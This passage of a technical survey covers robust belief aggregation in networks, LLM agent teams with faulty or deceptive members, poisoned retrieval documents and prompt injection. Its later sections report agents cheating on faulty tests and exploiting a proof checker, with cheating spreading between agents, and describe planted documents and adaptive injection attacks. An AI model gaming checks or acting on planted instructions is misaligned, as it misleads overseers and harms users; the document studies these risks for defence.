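so the member's belief in the truth falls from 99% to 6%. A report of 10^−300 would lower it to about 10^−28. The geometric average of the odds is an ordinary average of their logarithms, and like any ordinary average it gives an extreme value unlimited influence.

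Random error would almost never produce such a report, because an honest member that starts at even odds and correctly updates on its own signals has at most a 1 in 10^30 chance of ever being that wrong. The geometric average is therefore quite safe when signals are noisy but neighbours are honest.

An arithmetic average of the ten probabilities would still give 89%, since no report can be below zero. But the liar can repeat the false report in every round, and the report doesn't have to be extreme. Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, simulated nine members and three hypotheses. From round 20 on, one member always reported 10% for the true hypothesis and 45% for each of the other two. Neither kind of averaging recovered.

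### Trimming the evidence for each pair of hypotheses

*Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Su and Vaidya, 2016) proposes two rules that withstand up to f Byzantine members. Under the first, a member treats each neighbour's set of beliefs as a point in space, with one dimension per hypothesis, and looks for points that must lie among the honest members' points. This takes far too much computation. With three hypotheses, two possible liars and 30 sets of beliefs to combine, a member must examine 14 million subsets in every round.

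Their second rule replaces this with trimmed averages of single numbers. For every pair of hypotheses A and B, each member keeps a score for how strongly it favours A over B, measured as the logarithm of the odds. In every round, it drops the f highest and f lowest scores from its neighbours and computes

new score = average of its own score and the remaining ones + log likelihood ratio of all its own signals so far.

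In the example with the report of 10^−30, trimming one score on each side removes the false one, and the member stays at 99%.

Su and Vaidya prove that, with probability 1, every honest member's score for the truth over any alternative grows without limit. The rule requires two conditions to hold after removing the liars and any f further incoming links of each honest member. There must still be exactly one core group whose information can reach everyone else, and its members must together be able to tell the truth from every alternative. They argue that no consensus-based rule can work under weaker conditions.

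A member who bet on these scores as if they were probabilities would be far too confident, because the rule adds all past signals again in every round and so counts early signals many times. In an evenly linked network of ten honest members, the score after 1,000 rounds is about 50 times what a Bayesian who had seen everyone's signals would compute. The members still find the right hypothesis, but their overconfidence matters if they have to act early.

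### Taking the lowest belief

Mitra and colleagues' method uses the lowest belief instead of an average. Each member keeps a private and a public set of beliefs. It updates the private set by Bayes' rule, using only its own signals. For each hypothesis, it sets its public belief to the lowest of its private belief, its previous public belief and its neighbours' public beliefs, then rescales its public beliefs to add up to 1. If a member can rule out a false hypothesis, its belief in that hypothesis falls towards zero, and this low value spreads through the network.

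If everyone is honest, taking the minimum lets the whole network reject each false hypothesis at least as fast as its best-informed member could alone. Geometric averaging works only at the members' average speed, because uninformed members dilute the evidence. In one simulation, only one of five members had informative signals, which came up 70% of the time under one hypothesis and 50% under the other. At the long-run rates, belief in the false hypothesis falls to one in a million after about 160 rounds with the minimum and about 790 with the geometric average. With ten members and still only one informed, the minimum takes the same number of rounds, while the geometric average takes twice as many.

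Without trimming, however, this rule is even more fragile than an average, because if a member reports a belief of 10^−30 in the true hypothesis, that report is the minimum and everyone adopts it. In the version for networks with liars, each member drops the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' beliefs in each hypothesis before taking the minimum. A member with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours ignores them all and relies on its own signals.

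With up to f Byzantine members in each neighbourhood, every honest member still becomes certain of the truth with probability 1. But the least informative honest member who can tell the two hypotheses apart now sets the guaranteed speed, instead of the most informative. If that member's signals carry about a ninth as much information as the best member's, the 160 rounds could become about 1,400.

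The rule also needs more members who can tell the hypotheses apart. For each pair of hypotheses, any set of members who can't distinguish the two must include at least one member with 2f + 1 neighbours outside the set. Unless everyone can distinguish the pair, this requires at least 2f + 1 members who can. Unlike r-robustness, this condition is easy to check by computer.

In a fully linked network, Su and Vaidya's second rule also needs 2f + 1 informed members for each pair of hypotheses. A single agent with hostile sensors needs the same margin. The two rules differ more in storage. For 100 hypotheses, a member keeps 9,900 scores under Su and Vaidya's rule and 200 beliefs under the rule that takes the minimum. The minimum rule also protects informed members better, because their private beliefs don't depend on others' reports.

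Under both rules, a lone expert's knowledge can fail to spread. In the simulation with one expert, plain minimum-taking spread that knowledge to everyone. But if the members guard against even one liar per neighbourhood, they discard the expert's low belief in the false hypothesis as an extreme value, and nobody else learns the truth even though every member is honest.

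## Teams of language-model agents with faulty or hostile members

The results on networks assume that honest members follow the agreed procedure exactly. A program that computes trimmed averages does so, but a language model may misread a message, lose track of the procedure or invent a fact, and its mistakes can look much like lies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed runs of language-model agents to the faults that caused them. The largest group, 42%, were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a check it never ran.

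Even random hardware faults can cause plausible errors. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes experiments with random bit errors inside language models. Some errors produced obvious garbage, but others left the model fluent and led it to take a correctly formatted but wrong action, such as an unjustified change to a transaction. The simple check codes that Lamport recommended for detecting random faults wouldn't catch this, because the software around the model would attach a valid code to the wrong action.

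### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether groups of language models can solve a simple agreement problem. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and no agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, all agents send each other a proposed number with a short justification, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or fails after 50 rounds. The consensus is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

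If every member is honest, ordinary programs could finish after one exchange by all adopting the lowest number. In 600 runs without a hostile member, the language models reached valid consensus only 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

The wording of the prompt also affected success. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt described a cooperative game without traitors, and in 59.1% when it warned that there might be some. The warning also roughly doubled the time the agents took to agree. There were no traitors in either case, so the gap of 16 percentage points measures the harm done by suspicion, although part of it may come from the reassurance in the first prompt. The warning had little benefit to offset this harm because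 it didn't include a rule, such as trimming, for dealing with a traitor.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each number, the success rate fell further. The groups that failed almost always ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid value. Stalling is easy under these rules. With four hostile agents out of twelve, honest votes can end the game only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. But the hostile agents had instructions to prevent agreement, so the experiment provides little evidence about an opponent who wants the group to believe something in particular. They also had to send the same message to everyone, so they couldn't give different agents conflicting messages, as the traitorous commander does with his two lieutenants.

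### Self-reported and receiver-judged confidence

A group can try to give more weight to answers from members who know more. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a rule called CP-WBFT, in which each agent gives a confidence score with its answer. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. They report that this works even when six of seven agents are Byzantine, far above the classical limit of just under one third.

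However, the six supposedly malicious "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could. In one test, the strong agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. On a fully linked network, the seven agents' initial answers to mathematics questions were 70% correct on average. Even if the strong agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least about 65% of the time.

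That test used self-reported confidence. A second version of CP-WBFT uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. With the probe, all seven agents on a fully linked network ended up with the right answer to every question, although only one in seven initial answers had been right. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones wrong. The probe also needs access to every member's internal activity, which a hostile member could refuse or fake.

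None of this contradicts the classical limit, under which no procedure can guarantee agreement when a third of the members may behave in any way at all. A procedure can still succeed against a mild kind of behaviour, such as sincere mistakes by weak models.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when a member lies about its confidence. They also proposed an alternative called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent judges its neighbours' answers for itself:

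1. Score each neighbour's answer, and one's own, for how likely it is to be correct.
2. Among the neighbours that score lower than oneself, drop up to F with the lowest scores.
3. Write a new answer in light of the ones that remain, and repeat.

This resembles trimmed averaging, except that an agent drops only the lowest values, so the network needs fewer links. If at most F of an agent's neighbours are unreliable, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns the scores itself, so the guarantee does not protect against a false answer that it scores highly.

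In the main test on commonsense questions, four agents used GPT-5, two used the weaker GPT-4o, and one hostile agent gave wrong answers with a claimed confidence of 100%. Confidence weighting, which was reported to withstand six faulty members out of seven, failed against this one member that lied about its confidence. On a fully linked network, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under confidence weighting, while under receiver scoring it was 69.5% both before and after. These averages include the hostile agent, which was always wrong. The six honest agents' accuracy fell from about 81% to 17% under confidence weighting.

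The test had only 30 questions, so each one counts for more than 3 percentage points of an agent's accuracy. Receiver scoring also looked stable partly by luck, because the strong agents' accuracy moved between 67% and 83% over the six rounds and ended near where it began. Larger tests with small open models support the main result. On 500 mathematics problems, average accuracy in a fully linked network fell from 56.6% to 45.5% under confidence weighting and rose from 55.7% to 62.1% under receiver scoring.

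Another test used competition mathematics, with four honest agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and three hostile ones. The honest agents began with every answer right, but their accuracy fell to 10% under confidence weighting and 93% under receiver scoring. Three traitors in seven also exceed the classical limit, but a proposed mathematical solution can be checked, whereas a lieutenant in the classical problem cannot check what the commander told someone else. A majority vote on the initial answers would have done better than either rule, since the four correct agents would have outvoted the three hostile ones. The vote would also have needed only seven calls to a language model per question, compared with 91 for seven agents using six rounds of receiver scoring.

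Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, in which the hostile agent replays a weak model's answers. They point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and persist in its own error. A hostile agent that wrote false answers to appeal to the judges would be a harder test.

### Copies that share mistakes

A majority vote is most useful when the voters make different mistakes. Language models often make the same ones, particularly if they are copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game together, 18 of which independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code.

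A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to repeated attempts at mathematics problems, converts n correlated votes into an effective number of independent ones:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. No number of attempts can be worth more than 1 divided by the correlation, or 3.3 votes here. Telling the model to use a different strategy in each attempt did not solve the problem. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from language models, three calls had a correlation of 0.96, so they were worth 1.03 votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single call, whereas a majority of independent calls would have been right 64.9% of the time.

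The formula describes how much the vote share varies, not whether the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if shared influences never push the members' accuracy below one half, a majority vote with enough members still finds the truth, only more slowly. But on questions that mislead most members at once, adding votes doesn't correct the majority's answer.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how much error remains. In their model, each agent's judgement combines a part that all agents share with a part of its own. The private parts cancel out in a large group, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared part is bad enough. If each agent is right with probability *p* and the correlation between their underlying judgements is ρ, the error of a very large group is

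Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ).

Li and Hai estimated the correlation ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Between models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. For agents that are right 80% of the time, the formula then gives an error of 14% with unlimited voters, compared with 20% for one agent. Nine independent agents of the same accuracy would be wrong only 2% of the time. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and voting among three samples gained almost nothing.

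Asking an agent the same question several times is a weak test of its honesty or accuracy. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated, slightly altered queries to filter out both lies and hallucinations, treating both as noise of limited size. The method should catch an agent whose made-up answers vary from one query to the next, but a liar can repeat the same lie, and an honest model with a firm misconception will repeat that too.

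Shared errors are common even among models from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Under the 3f + 1 rule, a group of 31 can withstand ten faulty members. But if all 31 are copies of one model, a document planted by an opponent that fools one of them will probably fool most of the others, so the number of faulty members will probably be close to either 0 or 31. An opponent who can create new members doesn't need such a document, because a coordinated group can make one claim look as if it came from many independent sources, as Li and colleagues point out.

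One remedy is to give each model family one vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) argues that this helps when one family has many more members than the others, its members make similar errors, and every family is right more often than not. But Li and Hai found no clear link between family membership and shared errors after adjusting for the models' ability. So it seems safer to measure which models fail together than to infer it from their families.

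### Sincere mistakes and deliberate deception in the same team

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, compared sincere and deliberate errors directly. Their team answers multiple-choice questions about a long passage. Three agents write advice, three more write further advice after reading it, and a final agent, which can't see the passage, chooses the answer. The researchers gave some of the advisers a wrong answer. A "promoter" believes this answer to be correct and argues for it. An "opposer" also argues against the correct answer and may make up evidence. With Llama-3.1-70B as the final agent, its accuracy on 500 questions was as follows:

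| Wrong advisers out of six | Sincere (promoters) | Deliberate (opposers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 27.2% | 8.2% |

Without any advice, the final agent was right 46.2% of the time, so having six advisers, three of them deceivers, was worse than having none. The comparison probably understates the gap between deception and random error, because a promoter argues for its wrong answer as confidently as an honest adviser does for the right one.

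The team was more fragile when each adviser saw only part of the passage. With another model, Mixtral-8x22B, as the final agent, a single opposer in the second layer reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Removing a wrong adviser's contribution raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the version of the test, even though it also removed that adviser's part of the passage. This agrees with the classical theory, in which a member that falls silent does less harm than one that lies.

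A simple filter recovered most of the loss, bringing accuracy back to 82%. It sorts the second layer's advice into two groups by similarity of meaning and discards the smaller group. This works only while deceivers are in the minority, and it would also discard a lone expert's advice.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found a similar trade-off in teams that had to rank items by their usefulness for survival after an accident. One saboteur with the worst possible ranking barely harmed the result. The paper suggests that the team compromises between everyone's views, which dilutes the influence of the saboteur but also of a member who knows the right answer.

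In one Anthropic experiment, an agent chose between options such as routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while that of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

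Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting in general would fix one problem and worsen the other. That is true if their judgement stays the same. But Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so an agent that judges content better can improve on both.

An opponent can also choose where to introduce a lie and how to phrase it. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), an early study that injected mistakes, found that hierarchical teams lost only 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. But in one hierarchical system, *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a false claim reached every agent when it began with the supervisor, and only about 10% of them when it began with a worker. Phrasing had an even larger effect, as a false claim that rarely spread when stated plainly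 spread in most runs when it sounded official.

### When faults spread to honest members

Classical theory treats the faulty members as a fixed group, but language models can also pick up bad behaviour from each other.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Within 90 minutes of the start, the group had "solved" all the remaining problems. Other agents later challenged the cheating without outside prompting.

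In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads between agents. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could report the fault or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

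The next agent seems to learn from the cheat both that cheating is tolerated and how to do it. Vaid separated the two effects by changing only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer checked submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the method remained visible, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated.

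In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. A single planted cheater raised the share of agents that cheated from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An opponent who controls one member may therefore corrupt many others, and limiting the number of faulty members at the start doesn't prevent that number from growing.

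The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. The network experiments used a single OpenAI model, and none of its 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Warnings from honest members reduced cheating if they came before the cheat had official approval. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheater's work, compared with 12 of 80 when a teammate had also posted a warning and 2 of 80 when there were two warnings. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

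## A language model reading irrelevant, mistaken and planted documents

Even a language model that works alone relies on other people's text when it looks something up. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds documents that seem relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. An encoder turns the question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers. The search program picks the few documents whose lists are most similar to the question's, and the model receives them with the question and an instruction on how to use them. The model can then answer from recent or specialised material that was not in its training data.

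The search program selects documents that are similar to the question, whether or not they are true. Some may be irrelevant, others may contain honest mistakes, and an opponent may have planted a few. Unlike poisoned training data, a planted document can mislead the model without changing it.

### Random documents

A random encyclopedia passage is equally probable whatever the right answer to a question is, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and an ideal reader would ignore it. But in 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random passages to the one that contained the answer made some models more accurate, by up to about 35%.

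Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments with questions that people had typed into Google and 21 million passages, mostly from Wikipedia. They found the same pattern under the original settings. The small model MPT answered 18% of questions correctly from the right passage alone and 27% when six random passages came before it. Llama 2 improved only from 56.5% to 58.7%, which took fourteen random passages. A single random passage lowered its accuracy to 49%.

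The original settings strongly affected the results. They included instructions to answer in at most five tokens (words or parts of words) and to write a refusal code if no passage contained the answer, and they cut off every output after 15 tokens. Many wrong outputs were unfinished sentences or needless refusals. The newer Llama 3 scored 69% with twelve random passages but 15% with the right passage alone, where it usually wrote a placeholder such as a row of underscores.

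Mazuryk and colleagues then allowed 100 tokens, used the format the models had learned for conversations, and dropped the demand for short answers and the refusal code. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random ones added. Adding random passages lowered the scores of all five models they tested by between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points, though Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points when the instruction was worded differently. Most of the original benefit therefore came from the earlier restrictions, which hurt the models more when they had only one passage to read. Without those restrictions, the models were close to the ideal reader, who neither gains nor loses from random text.

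### Passages that resemble an answer

The wrong passages that search programs return are usually on the right subject but don't contain the answer, and these do more harm than random ones. In the replication under the original settings, adding one such passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 43%.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a useless passage is. They gave a model the question and that passage alone, and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is

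1 − (probability that the model declines).

For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", for example, a passage might give the birth date of his eldest son. The passage scores 0 if the model always declines to answer and 1 if it always answers.

The score also predicts how much a passage lowers accuracy when the right passage is present. Amiraz and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Adding a passage with a score below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, while adding one with a score above 0.8 lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Even the largest model's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. When asked which film featured a certain song, one small model named the film that the added passage had described as a popular misconception, although the right passage was also present.

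Better search makes the useless passages it still returns more harmful. Useless passages near the top of the results distracted the model more than those further down, and re-sorting the results with a second program made the top ones more distracting still. Amiraz and colleagues explain that a useless passage ranks high only when the search program mistakes it for a relevant one, and whatever causes that mistake also tends to mislead the model. Nobody is trying to deceive the model, but these errors don't behave like random noise, because the search selects passages that look like evidence.

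The same passages also tended to mislead all seven models, so asking several models gives limited protection, as with the committees whose members made the same mistakes.

Training on highly distracting passages can help a model when no passage contains the answer, but it can also make the model slightly less accurate when one does. Amiraz and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on such passages and another on ordinary search results. When no passage contained the answer, the version trained on distracting passages was right 32% of the time, compared with 20% for the other. When a passage did contain the answer, the figures were 60% and 63%. Training on distracting passages had apparently taught the model to rely more on its memory and slightly less on the passages.

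### Passages with altered facts

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested how a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B handles false text. Fasolino gave the model three passages for each question and altered some of them after the search, using simple rules that swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a negation. Fasolino counted the model as fooled if it answered correctly from the original passages but not from the altered ones.

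| Altered passages out of three | Fooled | Declined to answer | False detail appeared in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 34.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 62.9% | 15.2% |

Counting refusals as "fooled" overstates how often the model came to a false conclusion. When all three passages were altered, the model mostly declined to answer. Even when it repeated a false detail, more than half the time it added that it didn't have enough information.

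The steepness of the rise is also uncertain. The rules could alter a passage only if it contained something to change, so the table's rows cover different mixtures of questions. In the row with no alterations, the model declined 31% of the time, compared with 12% over all questions with the original passages. There were only 37 distinct questions, and the 95% confidence interval for three altered passages is about 52% to 92%.

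The control tests explain much of the result. The model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages, but only 77.6% with the original ones. When it received three true passages on other subjects, it declined every time, although it could answer most of the questions without passages, because Fasolino had told it to answer only from the passages. This instruction gives the model's prior knowledge no weight, so anyone who controls all three passages controls all the evidence the model uses.

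Designers have a reason for such an instruction, since what a model remembers can be outdated or made up. The questions here were about famous people and places, and the model could answer most of them unaided. On subjects missing from its training, it would gain more from good passages but have less knowledge to check bad ones against.

Fasolino's alterations were also mechanical. Nobody wrote them to be convincing or checked whether they worked on this model. They are closer to random errors than to a capable opponent's work, so the fooled rates are weak evidence of what such an opponent could achieve.

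### Mistaken and planted health advice

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, compared text that people had published with text written to mislead. They asked whether certain treatments work and gave the models web pages that assessors had judged helpful or harmful. They also used documents in which a language model argued for the wrong answer. With one document at a time, the share of correct answers to neutrally worded questions on general health was as follows:

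| Document | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Most effective planted type | 4.4% | 2.6% |

The harmful pages and the planted documents both supported the wrong answer, but the planted ones did so much more effectively. A web page addresses its own readers and may touch on the question only in passing, whereas the planted document existed to answer that exact question wrongly. (Some of the harmful pages may have been deliberately misleading too, so the comparison isn't purely between error and deception.)

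The models resisted better on questions about COVID-19, where GPT-4.1 was still right 19% of the time and GPT-5 31% after reading the most effective type of planted document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models more thoroughly against false claims about the pandemic. If so, a well-founded prior gives only a little protection.

Adding a helpful document didn't cancel out a planted one. When questions were worded in favour of the right answer, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time with no documents and 1.7% of the time with the most effective planted type. With one helpful and one planted document, it was right 39% of the time if the helpful one came first and 45% if it came second. If the two had cancelled out, accuracy would have stayed near 92.5%.

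The ratio of helpful to planted passages affected accuracy more than their order did. When GPT-4.1 received eight helpful passages and two planted ones, it answered every general health question correctly unless the question's wording presupposed the wrong answer. With two helpful passages and eight of the most effective planted type, it answered one of about two dozen questions correctly. An opponent who can publish many documents can therefore reduce accuracy by outnumbering the helpful ones.

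Amirshahi and colleagues also let a ranking program choose the ten passages. About 94% of its choices were planted, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13% of the neutral questions on general health correctly. The test favored the opponent, because planted documents made up more than three quarters of the collection. Their share of the open web would normally be much smaller, though an opponent only needs to plant most of the few passages that the search returns for one question.

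### Answers that a few documents cannot decide

A system can limit each document's influence by having the model answer separately from each one and then taking the most common answer. Suppose seven of ten honest documents lead the model to say "yes" and three lead it to say "no". If an opponent replaces one of the seven, "yes" still wins by six to four. Replacing two produces a tie. The answer is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of documents the opponent can replace, because each replacement can cut the lead by two, removing a vote for the leading answer and adding one for its rival. Planting a document in a list of fixed length has the same effect because it pushes out an honest one.

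This guarantee holds however persuasive the planted documents are, but it requires enough honest documents that each contain the answer. If only one has it, or if the model has to combine facts from several, the answers it gives from each document separately will mostly be refusals or guesses. Trimmed averaging in networks has the same weakness, since it discards a lone expert's knowledge.

The method also requires a separate call to the model for every document. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, found that RobustRAG, a guaranteed method from 2024 that combines several outputs of this kind, took about 27 seconds per question, compared with 6 seconds for their own method. On one set of questions, an attack lowered the accuracy of the model Mistral-7B from 61% to 26% in an ordinary system, but only from 67% to 66% with RobustRAG. With another model, Vicuna-7B, accuracy without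 any attack was lower with RobustRAG (48%) than in an ordinary system (67%).

Tan and colleagues avoid the repeated calls by choosing among documents before the model answers:

1. Form every possible group of three from the eight documents that the search returns, which gives 56 groups.
2. Represent each group as a list of numbers that encodes its meaning.
3. Find the group that has more than half of all the groups closest around it.
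4. Average the encoded documents in that group, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and pass the result to the model.

The guarantee requires that most groups contain no planted document. If one of the eight documents is planted, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. If two are planted, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee covers only one planted document. As the number of documents grows, the breakdown threshold for groups of three approaches 21%, compared with at most 50% when each document counts separately. Grouping lowers the threshold because one planted document contaminates every group that includes it.

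The guarantee also applies to the encoded text rather than the answer. It limits the angle by which an opponent can turn the final list of numbers. In tests with attacks, the average limit ranged from 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, the questions and the attack. An angle of 90 degrees already means a similarity of zero, so such a limit rules out very little. The measured results were much better. Attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time when about 20% of the retrieved documents were planted. But those attacks came from earlier work, and an opponent who knew the selection rule might succeed more often.

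*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) filters documents by judging their content. It breaks them into short claims, has a language model score how credible each one is, and builds its answer from claims that are both credible and relevant. Such a filter could keep a correct claim that appears in only one document, which a majority vote would lose. But a false claim gets through whenever the language model scores it as credible.

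### False claims and planted instructions

A planted document can also contain an instruction to the model, which researchers call prompt injection. For example, someone might add an instruction to a web page so that an assistant summarising the page sends a message or changes a file. Tran and colleagues list prompt injection separately from documents that serve as misleading evidence.

The distinction between false claims and planted instructions matters because more evidence helps only against false claims. Nine honest documents can outweigh one false claim about a treatment, but they contain nothing that opposes an instruction, and an attacker may need the model to follow it only once.

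In one respect, planted instructions should be easier to handle than false claims. An agent could ignore every instruction in a retrieved document without losing any information about the question, but retrieval would be pointless if the agent disbelieved every claim. However, a language model receives its user's instructions and the retrieved text in one long input, and has to work out for itself which parts have authority. Some designs therefore use ordinary software to restrict what retrieved text can make an agent do, which can prevent harmful actions but not false beliefs.

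### Fixed and adaptive tests

Developers often test defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, which may be older than the defence or aimed at other models. These attacks are easier to defend against than even an oblivious opponent, who at least knows the agent's rule.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failure and tries again. Against two defences that change how the prompt presents the user's task, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original tests had reported rates near zero. The image defence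 that judged pictures at several resolutions had failed in the same way.

Newer models resist better, but how much better depends on the attacker. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, reported results for 100 scenarios in which a planted instruction asked for a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. A team of AI agents based on Gemini 4 Argon looked for wordings that would work. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

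| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Roughly doubling the number of attempts raised the number of scenarios in which the most resistant model failed from 13 to 34, so a resistance rate means little unless the number of attempts is also given. Resistance also depends on the attacker's ability. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when the attacking agents used any of three weaker Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from a public competition between human testers succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

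The figures probably overstate the risk to finished products, because the researchers had switched off the protections that Google places around its Gemini models. A model may also be less likely to catch a harmless request than a harmful one. The tests didn't include models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Whether language models update as Bayesians

All these experiments measure answers, which don't directly reveal how a model changes its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examined the beliefs themselves. Three models played games in which they had to infer something hidden, such as another player's strategy, card or identity. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the hidden fact from the models' internal activity, and also asked the models directly. The internal beliefs were usually more accurate than the stated ones.

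To test for Bayesian updating, the researchers compared how much a model's odds changed after each observation with the likelihood ratio. If an observation should double the odds, a model that moves only half as far on a logarithmic scale multiplies them by about 1.4.

In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. For Llama 3.1 70B in the simplest games, even the size of the changes was about right. But the correlation between actual and correct changes fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the simple games, and by the third turn in poker and a word game about a hidden impostor. The changes also became too small. The models were gradually learning less, although the record of play was still short enough for them to read in full.

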